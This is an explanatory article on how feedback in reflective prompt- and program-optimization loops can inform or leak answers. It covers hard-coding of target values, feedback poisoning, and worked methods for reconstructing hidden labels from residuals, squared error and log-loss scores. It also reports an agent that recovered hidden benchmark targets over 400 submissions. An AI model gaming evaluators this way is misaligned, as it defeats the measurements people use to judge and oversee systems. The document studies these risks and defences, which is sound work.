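# Evaluator feedback for reflecting language models: what informs them and what leaks the answers

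## How a reflecting model learns from an evaluator

A reflecting language model reads feedback on earlier attempts at a task and revises the text that produced them. That text may be a prompt (the written instructions a model receives with each task), a program, a memory file or an answer. The model's weights do not change, so the method costs little compared with retraining and works on commercial models whose weights customers cannot modify. How well it works depends heavily on the feedback. A score alone gives the model little information. Feedback that includes the correct answers is much more informative, but the model can simply copy them.

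The *task model* attempts the task, and the *evaluator*, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores each attempt and returns feedback. The *reflector* is a language model, often the task model itself, that reads the feedback and writes the next version of the *artefact*, the text under revision. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to a model's weights from changes to the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it, and describes the second kind as usually faster and easier to undo. Many engineers call this surrounding structure a *harness*, and it can also be the artefact.

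### One turn of the loop

Most systems of this kind follow roughly the same cycle. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, a widely copied method for rewriting prompts, set it out like this:

1. The task model attempts a few items, three at a time in their experiments, under the current artefact. The software keeps a *trace*, the full record of the attempt: the model's output, its tool calls and whatever the programs it ran printed.
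2. The evaluator scores each attempt and attaches a text, such as a compiler error or a list of unmet criteria.
3. The reflector reads the current prompt, the traces, the scores and the texts, and writes a new prompt.
4. The task model attempts the same few items again under the new prompt.
5. If the score has gone up, the evaluator scores the new prompt on a second, larger set of items. A selection rule uses those scores to decide which prompts survive as parents of later ones.

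The cycle repeats until the budget of attempts runs out, and the process keeps the prompt with the best average score on the second set. *optimize_anything* (2026) defines the evaluator as a function f(x, e) = (s, ι), which takes an artefact x and an item e and returns a score s and "side information" ι. Almost all disputes about feedback are about what ι should contain.

Selection rules differ in strictness. *CALICO* (2026), a system for labelling text, rolls a revision back if performance falls by more than 0.005. In *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026), the reflector writes five revisions per turn, and in most variants only a revision that strictly beats its parent on three items goes forward. Both rules depend only on scores, so a revision that scores better for a bad reason passes as easily as one that scores better for a good reason.

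All this assumes that the artefact will be used on new items. But in what *optimize_anything* calls single-task search, the artefact is itself the solution, such as an algorithm for packing shapes, so it doesn't need to generalize. Agrawal and colleagues similarly used their loop to write low-level programs for an AMD chip. They used the same tasks for reflection and selection so that the loop could "overfit" them. GPT-4o averaged 4.25% use of the chip's vector units when it refined its own programs up to ten times, and 30.52% with the loop. This wasn't cheating, because the goal was fast programs for those tasks and there was no answer key to copy.

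If an evaluator gives the model the correct answer to an exam question, the revised answer will be right but won't measure the model's ability. The same message can be useful in one setting and a leak in another. Canedo (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, argues that an online service should answer a faulty request with the exact correction, so that the program calling it can retry at once. This helps someone who wants the request to go through, but it gives away the answer when someone is testing whether the calling model can work out the correction.

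### Three sets of items

An artefact that will be used on new items should be tested on new items, so careful developers divide their data in three. The reflector may read detailed results from the *feedback set*. Scores on the *selection set* decide which revision to keep. The *test set* is used only to measure the final artefact. Papers more often call these the training, validation and test sets. *CALICO* puts 15% of its examples in the feedback set, 42% in the selection set and 43% in the test set, and scores the test set once, at the end. In the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, the optimizers had full access to the text and labels of the feedback set but only to scores on the selection set. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) follows the same rule, so the reflector never sees the selection set's inputs or outputs.

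The walls exist because a *target value*, the correct answer to an item, causes different problems depending on its source.

Target values from the feedback set are the least worrying. A reflector may learn a method from them or may just copy them into the prompt, but copied answers are useless on other items, so they will not raise the score on the selection set. They can still raise the score at step 4 of the loop, where the task model retakes the same items whose answers the reflector has just read.

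Leaking answers from the selection set is worse, because it corrupts the step that chooses between prompts. A prompt that contains the answers to selection items scores higher than one that teaches the skill, so the selection rule keeps the wrong prompt each turn. A clean test set can still reveal the problem afterwards, but by then the rule may have discarded the good revisions.

If target values from the test set reach the reflector, no later step can detect the leak. The final score is then wrong and misleads people who use it to choose a system.

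A selection set becomes somewhat less reliable with use, even if the reflector never sees its contents, because choosing the highest-scoring of many revisions also selects for luck. Zhou and Cheng compared gains on the selection and test sets across 45 runs. On an instruction-following benchmark, prompts gained 10.7 points on the selection set and 2.9 on the test set. On graduate-level science questions, they gained 4.9 points on the selection set but lost 1.7 on the test set. On both mathematics datasets, however, gains were larger on the test set, and Zhou and Cheng caution that the gap reflects both luck in selection and differences in difficulty between the sets. The gap is a reason to keep a test set, but it does not measure cheating.

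The separation between the feedback set and the selection set is also easy to leave out. DSPy is an open-source framework for building programs out of language-model calls. According to its *GEPA in depth*, the selection set defaults to the feedback set when a developer does not supply one. The reflector then reads the same answers that are used to judge its success.

### One failed item, described seven ways

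The forms of feedback are easiest to compare on a single problem. DSPy's *Tutorial* on competition mathematics uses problems from the AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. One problem gives a symmetrical trapezoid with parallel sides of 500 and 650 and slanted sides of 333. The bisectors of the two left-hand angles meet at P, those of the two right-hand angles meet at Q, and the contestant must find the distance PQ. The solution subtracts the length of a slanted side from the average of the parallel sides, which gives 575 − 333 = 242.

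Suppose the task model skips the averaging step, subtracts from the longer side, and answers 650 − 333 = 317. The evaluator could report this failure in any of these forms.

| Form of feedback | What the reflector reads | What it can infer about the target value |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate score | "2 of 3 correct" | Next to nothing; the failure could be any of the three items |
| Pass or fail | "This item: incorrect" | It is not 317; 999 candidates remain |
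| Failure category | "Geometry: wrong length in the subtraction" | No number, but a capable solver can redo the step |
| Error string | "Assertion failed: expected 242, got 317" | The exact value |
| Residual (answer minus target) | "+75", or without the sign, "75" | With the sign, 242; without it, 242 or 392 |
| Target value | "The correct answer is 242" | The exact value |
| Full trace | The model's working, its tool calls, all program output | Nothing or everything, depending on what the programs printed |

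The order from top to bottom is only rough, because error strings vary in how much they reveal. The message "expected 42, got 41" looks like ordinary debugging output but contains the full target value, while "the answer must be an integer" doesn't contain the target. So a policy of allowing error messages but not answers has no definite meaning until somebody reads the messages. The sample code in *GEPA (Genetic-Pareto)*, a guide to the same optimizer in the programming language Ruby, returns a string with the expected answer, the model's answer, and advice to check accuracy.

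Canedo compared plain-English error messages with a separate list of machine-readable corrections, and in an early version of the experiment the two performed about equally well because the messages leaked the answers. They already contained the corrections, in the form of brand names, replacement ingredients and precalculated amounts. After an audit removed these, the list of corrections beat the messages by 37 to 40 percentage points on two Anthropic models. The audit also found a second leak, in which the software was pasting the experimenters' own notes about what success looks like into the task model's prompt. Some information remains even after this kind of cleaning. For example, a message that coconut milk is not traditional in French cuisine names no substitute, but it reduces the number of sensible guesses. A useful diagnosis probably can't avoid doing this.

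The table also mixes how much a message reveals about the answer with how much it explains the failure, two qualities that people often confuse. The number 242 alone doesn't explain the failure. The trace shows exactly where the model went wrong because it includes the step "650 − 333". A reflector could turn that into advice ("average the two parallel sides first") that helps with every trapezoid of this kind without mentioning an answer. Richer feedback doesn't have to leak more, but in practice it usually does, because evaluators compute their explanations from the answer key and nobody removes the key's contents from the feedback.

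### Hard-coding

When the evaluator's feedback shows the reflector the target values, the first risk is *hard-coding*, in which the reflector writes answers, or facts true only of the scored items, into the artefact. This harms anyone who relies on the score, because the artefact will do no better on new items than it did before.

The run log printed in the DSPy tutorial shows how ordinary this is. The evaluator there appends the correct answer and, for failed items, a full written solution. After reading three items, including the trapezoid problem, the reflector proposed a prompt that contained the general formula for PQ, which is the kind of lesson one would hope for. The prompt also gave "e.g., 242 or 321" to show how to format the last line. It did not improve on its parent, and the loop dropped it. An earlier proposal gave "227, 585, 601" as sample answers, and these are the solutions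 to the three kinds of problem whose methods it goes on to explain. The first, for example, satisfies the prompt's own digit equation, 99a = 71b + 8c. The score on the three items this proposal came from rose from two to three, and the loop kept it.

The copied numbers may have helped on those three items. On the selection set, which has 45 other problems, the score with the same prompt rose from 17 correct to 19. The three numbers could not have helped there, so the gain came from the advice or from chance. Without separate sets, we could not tell from the log whether the copied numbers caused the gain.

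A reflector can leak answers without any intent to cheat. In their standard instruction, Agrawal and colleagues tell the reflector to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and write it down, because the task model may not have it later. An answer to a scored item fits that description. Zhou and Cheng print a prompt in which the reflector, while trying to work out a formatting rule, copied a line of feedback almost word for word, including the remark that the answer was "EEEEE" but the correct one is "E".

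Filters catch some leaked answers. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, have a model write prompts with the reference answer in view, and they reject any prompt that reproduces too many of the answer's short character sequences. They concede that this measure stays low when a prompt rephrases the answer or states only the conclusion of a long solution. A prompt that gives only the number 242 from the end of a page of geometry would score low, for example, so they also check for phrases like "the final answer is".

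### Label reconstruction

A reflector can sometimes work out the answers even when the evaluator withholds them. In *label reconstruction*, it sees only residuals, verdicts or scores, but it submits many attempts and compares the feedback to deduce the target values. For the unsigned residual in the table, "off by 75" means the target is 242 or 392, and one more guess shows which. Label reconstruction does the most harm when the answers belong to the selection set or the test set, which the developers believe to be secret.

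*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) lists a case of this kind from EdgeBench, a set of tests for AI agents. In a task called cylinder_wake, an agent used the error figures for each test case to reconstruct the hidden targets over more than 400 submissions.

Pressure to raise a score is enough to produce either hard-coding or reconstruction, without any plan. Reconstruction looks more deliberate, and 400 submissions do suggest persistence, but a loop that makes small changes to its output and keeps those that reduce the error is doing what every optimizer does. When the output is a list of numbers that the evaluator compares with hidden answers, reducing the error also recovers those answers.

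### Feedback poisoning

*Feedback poisoning* requires an outsider with a motive, who alters the feedback or plants text that the reflector takes for feedback. The outsider could be a user who leaves ratings or the author of a web page that a tool call fetches. The attack depends on write access, so the outsider doesn't need to know any of the target values. It harms the artefact's owner and everyone who later uses the artefact. A poisoned prompt affects every item that follows, not just a single answer.

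Text feedback is more vulnerable to manipulation than a score. A false score can only affect which revision the selection rule picks, but DSPy copies the evaluator's feedback word for word into the reflector's prompt, and that feedback can contain instructions.

An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues gives an idea of the possible damage, although it had a different purpose. They inverted the score so that the loop rewarded prompts for making the task model fail, and required each prompt to still contain everything needed to solve the task. The winning prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems from 76% to 10%. It reads like a normal instruction mixed with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. When given this prompt, the model ended most of its responses with the placeholder from the formatting rule instead of an answer. The researchers controlled the whole evaluator,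 which an outsider seldom does, so the result doesn't show how easily such an attack would succeed in practice. But they used the ordinary reflector and selection rule, and reversing the score was enough to make these produce a harmful prompt.

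## What current optimizers show the reflector

When a task has one correct answer, published optimizers often show that answer to the reflector. They usually take it from the feedback set, where a leaked answer does the least damage. When many answers are acceptable, as with a haiku, they instead show the reflector which requirements the attempt failed. GEPA is the best-documented example, and it also runs inside DSPy and, by default, *optimize_anything*. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the reflector much more, letting it search a folder that holds the code, scores and full traces of every earlier attempt.

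| Method and task | What the reflector reads about an attempt | Target values included? | Where the items come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, finding Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA, HoVer) | Which relevant articles the search has not yet found | Yes, for the search step | Feedback set |
| GEPA, following precise instructions (IFBench) | Which constraints the response met and missed | No | Feedback set |
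| GEPA, hiding personal data from an outside model (PUPA) | A quality score and a privacy score | No | Feedback set |
| GEPA in DSPy's tutorial, AIME problems | The correct answer, plus a worked solution after a failure | Yes | Feedback set |
| *optimize_anything*, AIME problems | The problem, the model's reasoning and answer, the correct answer, a verdict | Yes | Feedback set |
| *optimize_anything*, programs for graphics chips | Compiler errors, actual and expected outputs, manual excerpts, speed | Yes | The tasks the programs are for |
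| *optimize_anything*, packing circles | Positions, overlaps, a picture of the result | No answer key | The one task |
| Meta-Harness, classification and mathematics | Code, scores and traces of all earlier harnesses | Wherever a trace contains them | One search set, for both feedback and selection |
| Meta-Harness, command-line tasks (TerminalBench-2) | The same | Wherever a trace contains them | The 89 tasks that also give the final score |

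Papers and manuals are good evidence of common practice, especially when they include sample code for developers to copy. They can't establish whether the practice does harm, which takes experiments comparing runs with and without the answers. The evidence is also narrower than it looks in the table. Omar Khattab, first author on the DSPy paper, also co-wrote the GEPA, *optimize_anything* and *Meta-Harness* papers, so these projects don't represent four independent decisions.

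### How GEPA passes feedback

Each item in GEPA is a pair (x, m). The task model receives the input x, while m holds what the evaluator needs for grading, such as the correct answer, a rubric or a set of unit tests. An ordinary metric μ compares the output with m and returns a number from 0 to 1. Agrawal and colleagues extend it to a *feedback function* μ_f, which returns the same number together with a text. The text can include anything the evaluator's software produced while computing the score, such as the compiler error behind a score of 0. Developers can also add explanations written by human graders.

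Because μ_f has access to m, it can copy any part of m into the text. The algorithm doesn't restrict this, so whoever writes the feedback function decides how much of the answer key the reflector sees.

GEPA can improve programs that call a model several times, with a separate prompt for each call. In each turn it picks one of these prompts, in rotation, and runs the program on three items from the feedback set. The reflector then reads:

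- the current wording of that one prompt;
- the inputs, reasoning and outputs of that step on the three items;
- the scores;
- the text from μ_f.

The reflector does not receive m itself, the selection items, or the task model's outputs and scores on those items. It also does not receive the other prompts in the pool or the rejected proposals from earlier turns, so a lesson from an earlier turn survives only if it is in the current prompt. The standing instruction asks for facts about the task and any "generalizable strategy" that worked, but does not warn against copying answers.

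After the rewrite, the task model retries the same three items. If the evaluator grades them as right or wrong, one more correct answer is enough to add the new prompt to the pool. This test saves money by filtering out useless rewrites, but it does little to catch prompts that copy the answers.

If a prompt passes, GEPA then scores it on the selection set. GEPA chooses which prompt to build on by *Pareto selection*, which keeps a prompt unless another does at least as well on every item and better on some. Always building on the prompt with the best average tends to leave the search stuck on one strategy. Suppose the selection set has four items. Prompt A solves items 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves items 3 and 4, and prompt C solves only item 2. GEPA drops C because A solves item 2 as well as items 1 and 3. It keeps B, despite B's lower average, because only B solves item 4. A is among the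 best prompts on three items and B on two, so GEPA picks A as the next parent with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average, here A.

The selection set therefore influences the reflector's work through scores on individual items, which determine which prompt the reflector receives next. The reflector never sees the items themselves. Most of the budget goes to this scoring. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments with one model, GEPA had a budget of roughly 1,800 to 7,000 attempts per benchmark but needed only 79 to 737 attempts on feedback items to reach its best performance.

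In those experiments, how much the feedback gives away depends on the task. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several articles, the evaluator lists the relevant articles that the program still has to find. This list is the answer key for the step that writes search queries. The paper's example of an optimized prompt suggests the query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which probably comes from a feedback item. For IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as mentioning a word at least three times, the evaluator names the constraints that the response met and those it missed. The IFBench test set uses 58 constraints that the optimizer never encounters, so feedback on a missed constraint cannot give away a test answer.

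Agrawal and colleagues describe no feedback text for their two mathematics benchmarks. In *optimize_anything*, a later paper with some of the same authors, the evaluator returns the correct answer for AIME problems.

### What DSPy's metric can reveal

In DSPy, the developer writes the feedback function, a short Python function called the metric. According to DSPy's reference page, its first argument is the complete "gold" example, so the metric can read the correct answer. One line of code determines whether the reflector can also read that answer.

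A metric may also return only a number. DSPy then uses a stock sentence as the feedback, "This trajectory got a score of" followed by the number. The reflector still receives the task model's reasoning, but it has to infer what went wrong from that. DSPy's in-depth guide describes this as a much weaker version of the optimizer.

A middle option is feedback that explains a failure without giving an answer. In the haiku example from DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a poem that names the season it is about scores 0 and gets the message "Don't reference the input season verbatim." The message identifies exactly what to fix. This case is easy because a program can check the rule and no single haiku is correct. Explaining a failure on an AIME problem takes more work, because someone would have to find the step where the reasoning failed, whereas the correct number is already in the dataset.

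Solved items can reveal answers too. In the first turn of the run logged in DSPy's AIME tutorial, the task model solved two of the three problems, yet the rewritten prompt contained all three answers. The tutorial's metric adds the correct answer to the feedback even when the task model was right, so the reflector received three answers that turn. The in-depth guide states that items with a perfect score drop out of reflection by default, but the reference page says GEPA uses the perfect-score setting to check whether *all* the items in a batch are perfect, which probably explains why the two solved items stayed in.

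Developers supply one metric for both the feedback set and the selection set. The metric writes the correct answer into its feedback text, so the optimizer must keep the text for selection items away from the reflector. A developer who writes a custom loop around such a metric must withhold that text too.

### Advice on splits and overfitting

GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the advice "Don't hold anything back" about feedback, and its list of things to include ends with reference solutions. It also recommends adding a written explanation to each correct label. For an email labelled urgent, for example, the explanation might mention its end-of-day deadline. This is sensible advice for diagnosis, and such explanations may teach the reflector more than the labels alone, but the reflector still sees the labels.

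For more than 200 items, the recommended split is 80% for the feedback set and 20% for the selection set. Below that, the split is usually half and half. DSPy's reference page also recommends using the smallest selection set that still represents the task and as many feedback items as possible. Agrawal and colleagues did the reverse on three benchmarks, with 150 feedback items and 300 selection items. A smaller selection set requires fewer evaluations, but luck affects the scores more. With 250 items, the 20% share is 50, so a single lucky answer raises a prompt's score by two points.

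This advice covers two sets, not three, so a developer who follows it still needs a test set.

Developers can counter overfitting by supplying a separate selection set. If they don't, DSPy uses the feedback set for selection and logs a warning that GEPA will overfit to those items and that this is useful when the developer wants the best solutions to those exact tasks. A developer who misses the warning will get the same overfitting on a task that requires generalization.

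According to GEPA's FAQ, early prompts sometimes contain specific content from training examples, and this is "normal behavior" that gives way to general rules as the run continues. That may well be what usually happens, but the FAQ gives no measurements. For users who want to prevent copying, it suggests the rule "avoid including specific values from feedback". The standard instruction doesn't include this rule, and adding it in DSPy requires a custom function because the optimizer raises an error if a developer passes in a different reflection template.

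The FAQ also describes a cycle for systems already in use, in which developers collect user feedback, add it to the training data and run GEPA again. This keeps the prompt up to date, but it lets outsiders write text that the reflector will read.

### The "Expected" field

Outside DSPy, a GEPA evaluator returns its side information as a dictionary whose fields the developer names freely. The sample code differs on whether to include the most important field, the correct answer. GEPA's *Evaluator*, a reference page on the project's own site, has a function that compares the prediction with the expected answer but returns only the input and the output. A guide to *optimize_anything* on Mintlify, a documentation hosting service, has almost the same function but adds the correct answer in a field named "Expected". The Mintlify pages may not be the project's own, so they are weaker evidence of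 what its developers intend, but a user who copies the guide's code will still include the correct answer in the side information.

The contrast is sharper in a GEPA guide on Mintlify about what makes side information useful. The guide recommends "Expected 42, got 17" over "Wrong answer". It gives "Wrong translation" as an example of bad feedback, partly because the expected translation is missing. In its example of a good revision, a model has answered 5 to "What is 2+2?", and the reflector proposes an instruction to double-check arithmetic "using the following format: 2 + 2 = 4". The proposed prompt contains the answer to the question the model got wrong.

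Another GEPA guide on Mintlify includes a unit-test template in which the evaluator returns the input, expected output and actual output for each failed test. Programmers rely on such messages every day. But if the artefact is a program, the reflector could make it pass those tests by adding one `if` statement per failed case.

Leaving out "Expected" hides only the answers to failed items, because an output scored as correct is itself the target value. Those are the answers worth hiding, since the task model can already produce the others.

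Answers can also reach the reflector by accident. GEPA has an optional setting that copies everything the evaluator prints into the side information, and a logging function that does the same for selected messages. The reference page recommends both to developers whose evaluators return only a score. With the setting on, a developer who prints the expected value while debugging could send it to the reflector, and checking the evaluator's return value wouldn't reveal the leak.

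### Earlier optimizers

Earlier methods gave the reflector less to read. In OPRO (Yang et al., 2023), the model reads a list of earlier solutions with their scores and proposes a better one. The list shows which wordings scored well but not why an item failed.

ProTeGi (Pryzant and colleagues, 2023) and TextGrad (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2024) added a criticism step, in which a model examines the examples that were answered wrongly and describes what is at fault. The next revision follows that description. Both borrow the word "gradient" from numerical optimization, where a gradient gives the direction in which to change a parameter. In Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023), an agent turns the feedback on a task into a written reflection and reads it before trying again.

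A method's name doesn't tell you whether the reflector sees target values. When Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with TextGrad, they gave both the same metric and feedback functions, except for feedback on individual steps, which TextGrad does not support. Any answers in the shared feedback were therefore available to both optimizers.

### Meta-Harness and the growth of context

Lee and colleagues argue that all these methods compress feedback too much. Information that a harness stores early in a task may hurt its performance many steps later, and a short summary is likely to omit the connection. Their reflector, which they call the proposer, is the coding agent Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6. After each evaluation, the software saves the harness's code, scores and raw traces in a new folder. The traces include prompts, tool calls, model outputs and changes to stored information.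 These files far exceed what the model can read at once, so it searches them with ordinary command-line tools.

In the run on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of long command-line tasks, the proposer read a median of 82 files per turn. About 41% were code from earlier harnesses, 40% were traces, and only 6% were score summaries.

The search log contains an example of what this access makes possible. The starting harness passed 64.4% of the tasks, and the first two revisions passed 58.9% and 57.8%. The two revisions changed different parts of the code, but both included a rewritten prompt with instructions to clean up files. The proposer compared them, attributed the drop to the shared prompt and removed it, and the next harness passed 63.3%. GEPA's reflector could not make this comparison, because it receives only one prompt and its latest results. One episode doesn't prove the diagnosis was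 right, but raw traces also outperformed summaries in an ablation by Lee and colleagues.

Lee and colleagues estimate how much text a single evaluation generates under each method, in the largest setting that method's paper considers. Their estimates are about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for OPRO, 8,000 for GEPA, 15,000 for TextGrad and 22,000 for AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. The estimate for Meta-Harness is 10 million, 1,250 times as many as for GEPA. This is a jump rather than a steady trend, since GEPA is newer than TextGrad but generates less text. These figures measure the text available to the proposer, which reads only part of it.

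So much material makes leaks harder to control. A GEPA developer can read the feedback function to see what it passes on, but the Meta-Harness proposer can open any file in the folder, so somebody has to check what the traces contain. In the classification experiments, the traces contain correct labels by design, because the harness learns from labelled examples and puts them in its prompts.

Meta-Harness also lacks GEPA's separation between feedback and selection. The proposer reads traces from a *search set*, and scores on the same set determine which harness is selected, so a harness with copied answers would score well. As protection, Lee and colleagues keep test results out of the folder. They also argue that cheating in code is easy to spot, because anyone who reads the program can see a hard-coded list of answers. This argument is more convincing for a short program than for the discovered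 harnesses, which run from about 100 to 1,000 lines.

For mathematics, they searched for a harness using 250 problems and tested the best one on 200 new problems. The harness could look up solved problems in a collection of more than 500,000, so they first removed any that overlapped with either set. Accuracy on the new problems rose by an average of 4.7 points across five models. Copying answers from the search set could not explain this gain.

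On TerminalBench-2, however, Lee and colleagues searched for harnesses and reported final scores on the same 89 tasks. They defend this as standard practice on a public leaderboard and point out that the benchmark is too small and expensive to divide without weakening the search. With the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, their harness passed 37.6% of the tasks, against 35.5% for the next-best entry. The gap is about two tasks, so luck in choosing among the candidates could account for much of it. They inspected the harnesses by hand and scanned them automatically for text specific to individual tasks. Such a scan can find a copied answer, but it will miss general-sounding advice that happens to suit these 89 tasks.

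## Theory: how many hidden answers a score can reveal

Label reconstruction, in which a reflector works out the hidden answers from its scores, often requires only simple algebra. Depending on the kind of score, it takes from one submission to about one per hidden answer.

### Three hidden numbers

Suppose the targets are 4, −2 and 7, and the reflector may submit any three numbers.

If the evaluator returns signed residuals (answer minus target), one submission reveals all the targets. Submitting 0, 0, 0 returns −4, 2 and −7, so the targets are 4, −2 and 7.

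With absolute residuals, the same submission of zeros gives 4, 2 and 7, which leaves the signs of the targets unknown. Submitting 1, 1, 1 then gives 3, 3 and 6. The first and third residuals fell, so those targets are 4 and 7, and the second rose, so that target is −2. Two submissions are enough to recover every target, however long the list is.

A total squared error looks much safer, because it merges all the items into one number. It takes four submissions:

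| Answers submitted | Total squared error | Target revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 16 + 4 + 49 = 69 | None yet |
| 1, 0, 0 | 9 + 4 + 49 = 62 | (69 − 62 + 1) / 2 = 4 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 16 + 9 + 49 = 74 | (69 − 74 + 1) / 2 = −2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 16 + 4 + 36 = 56 | (69 − 56 + 1) / 2 = 7 |

Changing one answer from 0 to 1 changes that item's squared error from y² to (1 − y)², where y is the target, so the total changes by 1 − 2y. If S₀ is the total when all answers are 0 and Sᵢ is the total when only answer i is 1, then yᵢ = (S₀ − Sᵢ + 1) / 2. The reflector can therefore recover all n targets from n + 1 submissions, one with all zeros and one for each item. Reporting the average or its square root instead doesn't prevent this, since the reflector can convert either back into the total.

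If the targets are whole numbers in a known range, the reflector can recover them with fewer submissions. Suppose it knows that all three lie between −49 and 49. After the baseline, it submits 1, 100 and 10,000, and the total is 99,870,462. The same algebra turns this into the weighted sum 1 × y₁ + 100 × y₂ + 10,000 × y₃ = 69,804. Only 4, −2 and 7 fit, so two submissions reveal all three targets.

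Recovering hidden answers this way requires control over individual submitted answers. An agent that submits a list of numbers, as in the EdgeBench fluid-dynamics task, has that control. A reflector that writes a prompt has much less, because its changes affect the answers only through the task model. In GEPA, the reflector also never sees the selection items, so it can't easily write a prompt that changes the answer to just one of them. A program is riskier than a prompt because it could count its calls and return a different answer on, say, the third call.

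### Right and wrong answers

Accuracy on yes-or-no items reveals less per submission, but the method is the same. For example, if five items have hidden labels 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, submitting all zeros scores 2 out of 5, so two of the labels are 0. Changing only the first answer to 1 lowers the score to 1, so the first label is 0. Starting again from all zeros and changing only the second answer raises the score to 3, so the second label is 1. Two more submissions reveal the third and fourth labels, and the fifth must be 1 because the reflector has already found both zeros. In general, n submissions reveal n binary labels.

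Changing many answers at once can be faster, but there is a limit. Accuracy on 1,000 items has 1,001 possible values, so each score carries at most about 10 bits of information (one bit settles one yes-or-no question). Binary labels for those items contain 1,000 bits if every combination is possible, so no method can guarantee recovering them from fewer than 101 scores. If the evaluator instead marks each item right or wrong, one submission reveals every label, because a wrong 0 must be a 1.

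### Log loss

Machine-learning competitions often ask for probabilities and grade them by *log loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability the contestant gave to each item's true label. A single exact log-loss score can encode every label in the dataset. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this with prime numbers.

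For the five labels above, the attacker assigns the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 to the items and submits p / (1 + p) as the probability that each label is 1, which gives 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. The evaluator returns a loss of about 0.747. The attacker multiplies the loss by −5, raises e to that power, and multiplies the result by 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912. If the score is exact, the result is 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. No other set of primes has that product, so the second, third and fifth labels are 1 and the others are 0.

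Computers store numbers with limited precision, which weakens the attack. In simulations with 64-bit arithmetic, a single submission recovered every label for up to 10 items and failed completely above 47. Probing only a few items per submission avoids this problem. For 25,000 film reviews, 5,000 submissions recovered every label, and the calculations took about 53 milliseconds.

Adding random noise to the score doesn't necessarily protect the labels. If the attacker knows roughly how large the noise can be, it can choose probabilities so extreme that any two labelings produce losses further apart than the noise. In theory a single submission is still enough, but the numbers become enormous. In practice, one submission recovered 12 labels with noise of up to 0.01, and 6 labels with noise of up to 1. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues,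 2021) later proved similar results for a broad class of other loss functions.

The attack has also worked in a real competition. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, entered a cervical cancer screening contest on Kaggle, a competition website. In the contest's first stage, Kaggle reported the log loss on all 512 test images, each in one of three classes. Whitehill submitted carefully chosen probabilities for up to six images at a time, and 1/3 for each class of the other images whose labels he didn't yet know. After 98 rounds, he had recovered all 512 labels and placed fourth among 848 contestants with a loss of 0.00000, without training a classifier.

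Kaggle ranked the second stage on a larger set, in which about 75% of the images were new, and he fell to 225th. That was still a high rank for someone who had guessed blindly on every new image. It probably reflects the labels he already knew, because the organizers had left the 512 old images in the final set. Adding new items to a leaked test set reduces the effect of the leak but doesn't remove it.

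### Overfitting without learning any answer

A score can become misleading even when the reflector hasn't worked out a single label. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs only random guesses:

1. Submit k random lists of zeros and ones.
2. Discard every list whose accuracy is below one half.
3. For each item, take a majority vote among the remaining lists.
4. Submit the result.

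A slightly stronger version keeps the bad lists and flips every answer in them, so a list that is 48% correct becomes 52% correct.

With 1,000 items, a random list typically scores a point or two above or below 50%. After the reversals, the lists average 51.3% accuracy. A majority vote amplifies this small advantage because the errors in different lists are mostly independent and tend to cancel. For k submissions and n items, the expected accuracy of the vote is about Φ(√(2k / πn)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 250 submissions and 1,000 items, that is Φ(0.40), or about 65%. Accuracy on new items stays at 50% because nobody has looked at the questions.

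If a contestant wrote down 251 lists before seeing any scores, the usual formula for statistical error would put all 251 reported accuracies within 6.8 points of the true ones, with 95% confidence. The majority vote's reported accuracy is off by 15 points. The formula doesn't apply to it because the contestant built that list from the scores of the others. Statisticians call this *adaptive* use of the data, and every reflection loop does it. A loop that keeps the prompts with lucky scores and merges their wording resembles the majority vote, though the effect is probably smaller because a prompt can't set each answer independently.

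### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is to report a score only when it is clearly better than the previous best. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. Choose a step size η, such as 0.01, and set the best error rate so far, R, to infinity.
2. Compute the error rate of each new submission.
3. If it is below R − η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, report it and store it as the new R.
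4. Otherwise, report the old R again.

This stops the one-answer-at-a-time attack. Changing one answer out of 1,000 moves the error rate by 0.001, so the contestant sees the same number whether the change was right or wrong. It also weakens the random-vote attack, because each improvement makes the next one harder to reach by luck.

For k submissions and n items, Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable η, the reported best score stays within roughly (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) of the true best with high probability. If the evaluator reports every score, the error can grow as √(k / n). The proof counts the sequences of replies that a contestant could receive. There are relatively few, because an error rate can fall by η only about 1/η times and a repeated R carries little information. The ordinary statistical formula applies to each sequence separately, and adding up the chances of failure bounds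 the chance that it fails for any of them.

The guarantee assumes that the items are independent random draws from the same population as future items, and that the contestant learns nothing else about them. It covers only the best score so far. It is also weak for small sets. With 1,000 items and 250 submissions, the guaranteed margin of error is more than 30 percentage points even with the best choice of η.

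The Ladder performs much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt attacked a version that sets its own step size, on a test set with 4,000 hidden labels. The attack biased its scores only slightly, but made scores under full reporting badly inaccurate. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle photo contest. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, with no statistically significant differences, so honest contestants would have lost little.

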